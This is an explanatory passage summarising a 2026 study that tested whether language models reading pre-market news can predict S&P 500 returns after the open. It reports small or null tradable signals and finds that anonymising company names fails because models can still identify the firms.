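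However, a headline can predict a day's return without helping a trader if the price moves before anyone can buy. *Thinking Fast, Trading Late* (Dehkordi, Parvini et al., 2026) tested this in November with news about S&P 500 companies. It used decision models, which are language models that give probabilities for set questions instead of writing text. Each model read the news up to 15 minutes before the market opened and predicted how the company's shares would do relative to the market and its industry.

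They took unusual care to avoid fooling themselves:

1. They wrote down their hypotheses before analysing any data.
2. They trained their own model, Laya-Fin, on news and returns from July 2024 to June 2025, and made all their choices on the second half of 2025.
3. They locked away the results for January to July 2026 until they had fixed the analysis, and then opened them once.

Predictions from three commercial models had a correlation of 0.074 to 0.077 with the move from the previous day's close to the opening price, but about zero with the move after the open. The models had interpreted the news correctly, but the price already reflected it by the time a trader could buy at the open.

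Laya-Fin's predictions of the whole day's move had correlations of 0.055 and 0.065 in the two quarters used for making choices, but only 0.020 in the locked test. The locked test result has a t-statistic of 1.7, so it could be luck or a small real signal. None of the trading strategies planned in advance made money convincingly after costs and a correction for the number of strategies tried.

Dehkordi and colleagues cite a study by Alejandro Lopez-Lira and Yuehua Tang in which ChatGPT's reading of overnight headlines also predicted a small further price move between the open and the close. Trading on these predictions became unprofitable once buying and selling cost 0.20%.

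The study also casts doubt on hiding names as a safeguard when models read news. After removing names, people and dates, Dehkordi and colleagues asked each model to pick the right company from four in the same industry. The commercial models were right 62–74% of the time, compared with 28% for a simple baseline. A story about a phone launch or a drug trial can identify a company without naming it. The Chinese test used only prices, and a list of past returns rarely identifies a company, so the disguise there was probably much better.

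This weakness makes the negative result more convincing. All the models were released after July 2026, so their training data may have included the outcomes of some of the stories, yet they still could not predict what happened after the market opened. Dehkordi and colleagues have registered a further test on news published from 22 October 2026, after the models' release, so the models cannot have memorized the outcomes, but they had not yet run it when they published.
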